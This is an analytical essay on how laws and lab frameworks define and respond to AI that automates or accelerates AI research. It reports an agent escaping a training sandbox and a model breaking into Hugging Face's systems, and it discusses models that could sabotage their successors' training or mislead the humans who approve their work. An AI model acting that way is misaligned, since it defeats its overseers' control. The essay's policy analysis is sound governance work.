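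Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill, which would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, even for use inside a company. The first characteristic is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

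A model could be illegal under the bill before anyone had used it for research, because the bill says "capacity". The word "or" means the bill also covers human-directed acceleration, so a model could be illegal even if people directed everything it did. Laboratory A's models would be illegal because they automate the research, however slowly. Laboratory B's would be illegal if doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

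But the bill may cover far more than its supporters intend. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today. It points out that the sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That is a fair reading if automating part of the research is enough. If "automate" means automating the whole process, current models probably fall outside that half of the phrase, and whether the bill covers them depends on the word "greatly". The ambiguity is serious because the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, gives a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

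Casar has since called for a narrower measure. In November, the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on social media. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. He said "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" until there is better control of the situation. According to Reason, when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill.

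A narrow ban would need its own definition, and the definitions in use differ on whether people can take part:

- Reason describes recursive self-improvement as AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A ban on that could well have covered Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, although people were directing it.
- Fortune (2026) describes AI that designs and builds the next generation "with little human intervention". Courts or regulators would have to decide how much intervention counts as little.
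- OpenAI's framework equates it with fully automated AI research and development. A company could avoid a ban on that by keeping a person in the process.

Only the last of these is a strict autonomy test. No company is known to do research that way, so this test would be the easiest for companies to accept and would change the least about what they are doing now.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the federal government track AI self-improvement through NIST, its standards agency. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Tracking could give Congress better evidence for choosing between a test of pace and a test of autonomy, though it would not restrain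 anyone by itself.

### Promises to keep people involved

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, lists among the company's goals building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". In the same post, as quoted by Narayanan, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and should not be pursued "unless and until it can be done safely". It warned that people might otherwise be unable to oversee research they no longer understood.

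This is an autonomy criterion, but a weak one as worded, because an employee who approves 200 experiments in an hour is still part of the loop. The aim also has to fit with OpenAI's plan to move by March 2028 from its research intern to an automated researcher that, as Fortune describes it, could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. People would then give up one decision they make today but could keep others, such as how to divide the chips and whether to release a model. An outsider could check the promise only if OpenAI listed the decisions that people will keep.

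Anthropic has said that it may require human approval for some research decisions. An inspector could check this more easily than a general role for people, because it concerns particular decisions. But the requirement would achieve little if the approvals became a formality.

### Where autonomy remains in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's AI research threshold doesn't specify whether people make the decisions, but the company uses autonomy elsewhere in the same policy, for example in the rule on which models its Risk Reports must cover. The reports must include any internally deployed model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic promises to include in this category, at a minimum, any model it is deploying internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

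The autonomy test therefore limits Anthropic's discretion. The company may include an internal model it considers risky enough for other reasons, but it cannot leave out a model that is doing large-scale research without people. The test depends on how the company uses the model, so Anthropic can apply it without first estimating how capable the model is or how fast research is moving.

The rule may also set a deadline. Risk Reports are published every three to six months, and a company can do a lot of research in that time. But Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has analysed publicly. The policy treats large-scale autonomous research as a sign of such risk, so the natural reading is that this research would normally trigger the 30-day deadline.

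The rule has the usual weaknesses of an autonomy test. It does not define how much research counts as "large-scale", and a model might not count as "fully" autonomous if a human gives its work token approval. A Risk Report would cover a model that doubled the pace of research under human direction only if Anthropic judged that its risks warranted inclusion, or after the model's public release.

The policy's section on misalignment uses autonomy differently, to mean an ability of the model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used widely inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors.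 A system could meet this description even if a person approved every experiment, because a model capable of subterfuge might mislead that person. This use of autonomy is better suited to the danger of sabotage than asking whether any human remains in the process.

### Combining the two tests

A policy could trigger a warning when either test is met or only when both are. An invented example shows the drawbacks of each choice. Suppose regulators assess 1,100 AI companies, of which 1,000 are doing nothing dangerous. Of the other 100, 60 are doing very fast research under human direction, 20 are doing fast research without people, and 20 have a slow closed loop that could soon speed up.

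The pace test misses one in four fast cases and wrongly reports one in ten slow cases as fast. The autonomy test finds every closed loop but also flags one in twenty harmless companies, perhaps because those companies tune training settings automatically. The two tests' errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Dangerous cases caught, out of 100 | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
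| Pace test alone | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| Autonomy test alone | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Either test | 85 | 15 | 145 |
| Both tests | 17 | 83 | 5 |

Requiring both tests nearly eliminates false alarms but misses all 60 cases of fast research under human direction. OpenAI's Critical level would work in much the same way if the company required full automation as well as a fivefold pace. Accepting either test catches the largest number of dangerous cases but also raises the most false alarms. The exact numbers depend on the invented mix of cases. The autonomy test would do far better if hardly any dangerous research involved people, but the evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise.

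The right choice also depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm halts a company's training runs, 145 false alarms would be very hard to defend, but they may be acceptable if each requires only a published analysis. Anthropic's rule for Risk Reports already resembles the "either" design, since a judgement about risk or autonomous use can bring a model within its scope. A false alarm under that rule leads only to some extra writing.

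A policy could also attach different consequences to the two tests. If research ran without people, outside inspectors would check whether anyone could still follow and stop it. If research became much faster, the response would aim to give safety teams and governments more time. A company that merely tuned its training settings overnight would face an inspection rather than a halt. This would make false alarms less disruptive, but it would not reduce the number of missed cases. A company with a token approver could still avoid the inspection unless inspectors also tested its reviewers.

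At the end of November, OpenAI proposed a design that needs no estimate of pace. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each of a series of capability thresholds that they had adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor the model. It has not yet specified where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

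Such checks would come more often as research sped up. If a company reached a new threshold every six months, doubling its pace would bring one every three months, whether or not people directed the work. Each time, the company would have to show again that people could monitor its models. A slow company with excellent oversight would have to do the same, though less often. The checks would miss a loss of human control between thresholds, including a closed loop that had not yet produced a more capable model.

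A test of autonomy would also depend on a good measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The other tests would matter a great deal because much recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, which doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting text. The check on monitoring would also have to account for the amount of work, since a researcher may be able to follow one agent's reasoning closely but not the reasoning of fifty.

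## What must a developer do once a threshold is reached?

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that its AI research threshold had been met, and a week later OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. Neither company had promised to slow its research when this happened. Most safeguards that developers attach to these thresholds protect a model from theft or check whether it might sabotage its developer's work. Few would hold research back, and the strongest of those apply only at a higher level or depend on what competitors do.

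### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic sets out two lists of safeguards for its threshold. The first contains what it plans to do whatever other companies do:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious conduct by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from Claude's published constitution
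- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings, and test whether its auditing methods can be fooled
- find more ways around its own safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programme do
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, subject to outside review

Much of this work is part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

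The second list is what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do at this threshold. A developer should make a strong argument that no outsider, even a leading state, and no insider, even the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Because AI may by then have produced much of the evidence, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether a model has manipulated it. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if other developers don't.

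The two lists differ most on protecting models from theft. Anthropic recommends security at roughly level 4 of RAND's five-level scale, which should withstand most operations by the leading state hacking agencies. For itself, the company plans to complete research projects on security. It could fulfil this plan by finishing the projects and concluding that level 4 is feasible but very expensive, even if its models remained less well protected than level 4 requires.

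The November declaration exposed a gap in the rule on outside review. Anthropic must get a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, must approve them. But a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and the company had just said that Mythos 5.2 did not. Read literally, the rule does not require a review even though Anthropic has met its threshold. The plan in the first list mentions review without this condition, so the company could also read its policy the stricter way. Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

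Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument for safety or no longer had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were as good.

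Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors, two with convincing safeguards and one that publishes nothing. Anthropic has no clear lead and cannot show that all its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies. This situation is probably the most likely, and it may describe November 2026, since Anthropic would have struggled to show that OpenAI was not close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

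### OpenAI's High and Critical requirements

The only safeguard OpenAI lists for a model rated High on self-improvement is security controls that meet its High standard. Under that standard, staff get access only to what their jobs require, more than one person approves changes to critical infrastructure, a team watches for intrusions around the clock, and outside auditors check the controls. These measures mainly address theft by outsiders or employees.

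OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity. It has no such requirement for self-improvement, although a model that speeds up OpenAI's research does so mostly inside the company. OpenAI partly makes up for this by requiring a misalignment report for any model rated High.

OpenAI's rules for the Critical level apply during development, even if it never plans to release the model, and they also cover a model that it forecasts will reach that level. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. To resume, it would also need safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI had not worked out the Critical standard in the 2025 framework and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

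This is the only rule from the three leading companies that would stop development outright because a model reached an AI research threshold. If OpenAI reads its fivefold indicator literally, the rule could apply to research that people direct, but not to a fourfold speedup.

OpenAI could also relax its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

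OpenAI has paused training in 2026 because of incidents, not self-improvement ratings. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

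OpenAI has since gone beyond what its framework requires at High. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after the GPT-6.2 card, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release. OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. One clear advantage over a threshold is that the requirement would apply to every large run, so nobody would have to estimate how fast research was going or decide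 whether people were directing it.

### Google DeepMind's security levels and safety case

Google DeepMind recommends RAND security level 3 for its acceleration level and level 4 for its automation level. The level is lower for acceleration because Google DeepMind expects the speedup to come from models combined with workflows, so a thief who took only the model would gain less. At level 4, it would isolate the model's weights further and strengthen data centre security. It says the whole industry must adopt that level. It also allows itself to use other security that it judges adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

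A model at either level also needs a safety case before external release or high-risk internal deployment, which can include automating AI research. The safety case might rest on restricting what the model can do, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to be better aligned. It mainly addresses sabotage by the model, but also large-scale misuse.

Further development doesn't require a safety case, but the security requirement still applies. If a model reached the automation level halfway through training, Google DeepMind could finish training it and start work on its successor. It would need the safety case only before using the model for research. Writing and approving the case could delay a speedup in research.

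At the acceleration level, researchers would already be using the model, and Google DeepMind does not say whether they would have to stop while the company prepared its safety case.

### Would any of these slow the research?

| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Would it slow human-directed research? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: security research | Theft | No |
| Anthropic: logs of AI development | Misuse by insiders, sabotage by the model | Only through its cost |
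| Anthropic: alignment assessments | Sabotage by the model | Only if a bad result delays use |
| Anthropic: in-house attacks on its safeguards | Misuse by outside users | No |
| Anthropic: external review | Poor judgement by the company | No |
| Anthropic: conditional delay | All of them | Yes, if competitors meet the conditions |
| OpenAI: High security controls | Theft, misuse by insiders | Only through their cost |
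| OpenAI: halt at Critical | Pace of progress, loss of control | Yes, but only at about five times the 2024 pace |
| Google DeepMind: security levels 3 and 4 | Theft | Only through their cost |
| Google DeepMind: safety case | Sabotage by the model, misuse | It could delay use of a new model |

Laboratory B, where people direct the research and AI has doubled its pace, could adopt almost everything in this table without slowing down. Even if it guarded its models well, logged every experiment and found no sign of sabotage, its safety team would still have half as long to prepare for each new model. These safeguards are worth having, because theft and sabotage become more dangerous when models are more useful for research. But they do little about the lack of preparation time, which was the main reason for worrying about faster research.

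Safeguards against sabotage or theft can, however, slow research a little as a side effect, whoever makes the decisions. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20 percent of compute as overhead. If that left a fifth less compute for experiments, and labour and compute mattered equally, algorithmic progress would slow by about 11 percent. Google DeepMind accepts that level 4 security may have "substantial innovation costs".

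### The dropped commitment to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it could keep the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy. It also dropped its promise that, if a model reached AI R&D-4, it would make a written case that it had reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels.

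Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one careful company stopped and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. The careful company would also no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

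Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. They say that breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have been a convincing warning to everyone else. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic used it to acknowledge unacceptable risk and justify going ahead anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding Anthropic's new reports and goals.

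Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let the company lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had also thought a pause unlikely, and would rather a company admit its limits than retain a promise it will not keep.

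The change still matters when Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and must strengthen them only if it has evidence about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its promises about competitors apply, and in those cases the policy now favours continuing over caution.

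Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. Its November declaration fits that argument, since the company announced a crossing that outsiders could not have proved. But the declaration had so few automatic consequences that we cannot tell from it what Anthropic would have done if crossing the threshold had required a pause.

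The collective action argument is strongest against a long pause by one company and much weaker against small steps. Williams and Freund list some small steps that Anthropic could have promised unconditionally, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models.

### What Anthropic has done since November

Twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks, with the start of the model's initial training moving from November to January. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei,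 2026), so that work on the risks could keep up.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future AI more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out this step and proposes principles for legislation, under which the wait would last 60 to 90 days.

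Unlike most of the safeguards in the policy, the wait applies directly to human-directed acceleration. Researchers may not use the new model to improve its successors even if they approve every step. But it slows them only by the difference between the new model and the one they already have. Suppose a company produces a better model every 90 days, and each one would raise its pace of research from 1.8 to 2 times normal. (In reality the starting point would rise with each model, but one generation is enough to show the effect.)

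| Wait before using the new model | Average pace over the 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 times normal |
| 14 days | 1.97 times normal |
| 60 days | 1.87 times normal |
| 90 days | 1.80 times normal |

A 14-day wait barely restrains a company moving at twice its old pace. It would matter more in a runaway process, where generations keep getting shorter, because 14 days is half of a four-week generation. If each model had to help build the next, the wait would also limit the company to 26 generations a year, compared with four to six under the proposed law.

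Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate. He assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

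Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires neither the delay nor the wait, and the company calls the wait an experiment. It could end either without breaking a commitment. Still, Anthropic delayed its model by six weeks without waiting for a competitor to do the same, which suggests that it could have promised at least a short delay in advance.

Anthropic had completed one of its listed plans before the declaration. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6, almost three months early, the company met its goal for testing its own safeguards. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of its bug bounties. This helps protect against misuse by customers but does not affect the pace of research.

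### What the law requires

Outside rules reach internal use of AI to some extent, but none of them sets a limit on how fast AI research may go.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. But the act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so a doubling in the pace of research would not count by itself.

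New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's law, including on internal use. It is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Like California's law, it has no threshold for AI research.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess loss of control, among other risks, and consider whether a model could automate AI research. This is the most direct reference to AI research in any of these rules, but the code sets no required speed or level. The act mainly covers models on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

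OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, keeps little of its voluntary threshold. It treats self-improvement as one source of loss of control and sorts models into three tiers by their skill, autonomy and ability to deceive, but the tiers do not include the pace of research. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. If a well-behaved model doubled OpenAI's pace of research under human direction, the speedup would not move it to a higher tier.

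Williams and Freund note that Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Both companies therefore keep their AI research thresholds in voluntary policies, while the laws bind them most directly to their compliance frameworks. This limits how far a regulator could hold Anthropic to the plans in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

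If no company wants to slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to accept the same limits. OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that would set such limits on November 30, the same day as Amodei's essay. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, which is close to Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without checks or penalties, a developer that suspected a rival of cheating would have the same reason to press ahead as it has now.

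An agreement with credible checks could also make Anthropic's existing promises more effective. Its policy commits it to delay when all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe and its own safeguards are worse. At present, this commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors keeps its safeguards secret. If every leading company had to demonstrate its safeguards to the same inspectors, Anthropic would know whether its competitors had contained the risk, and it would have to delay if they had and its own safeguards were worse.
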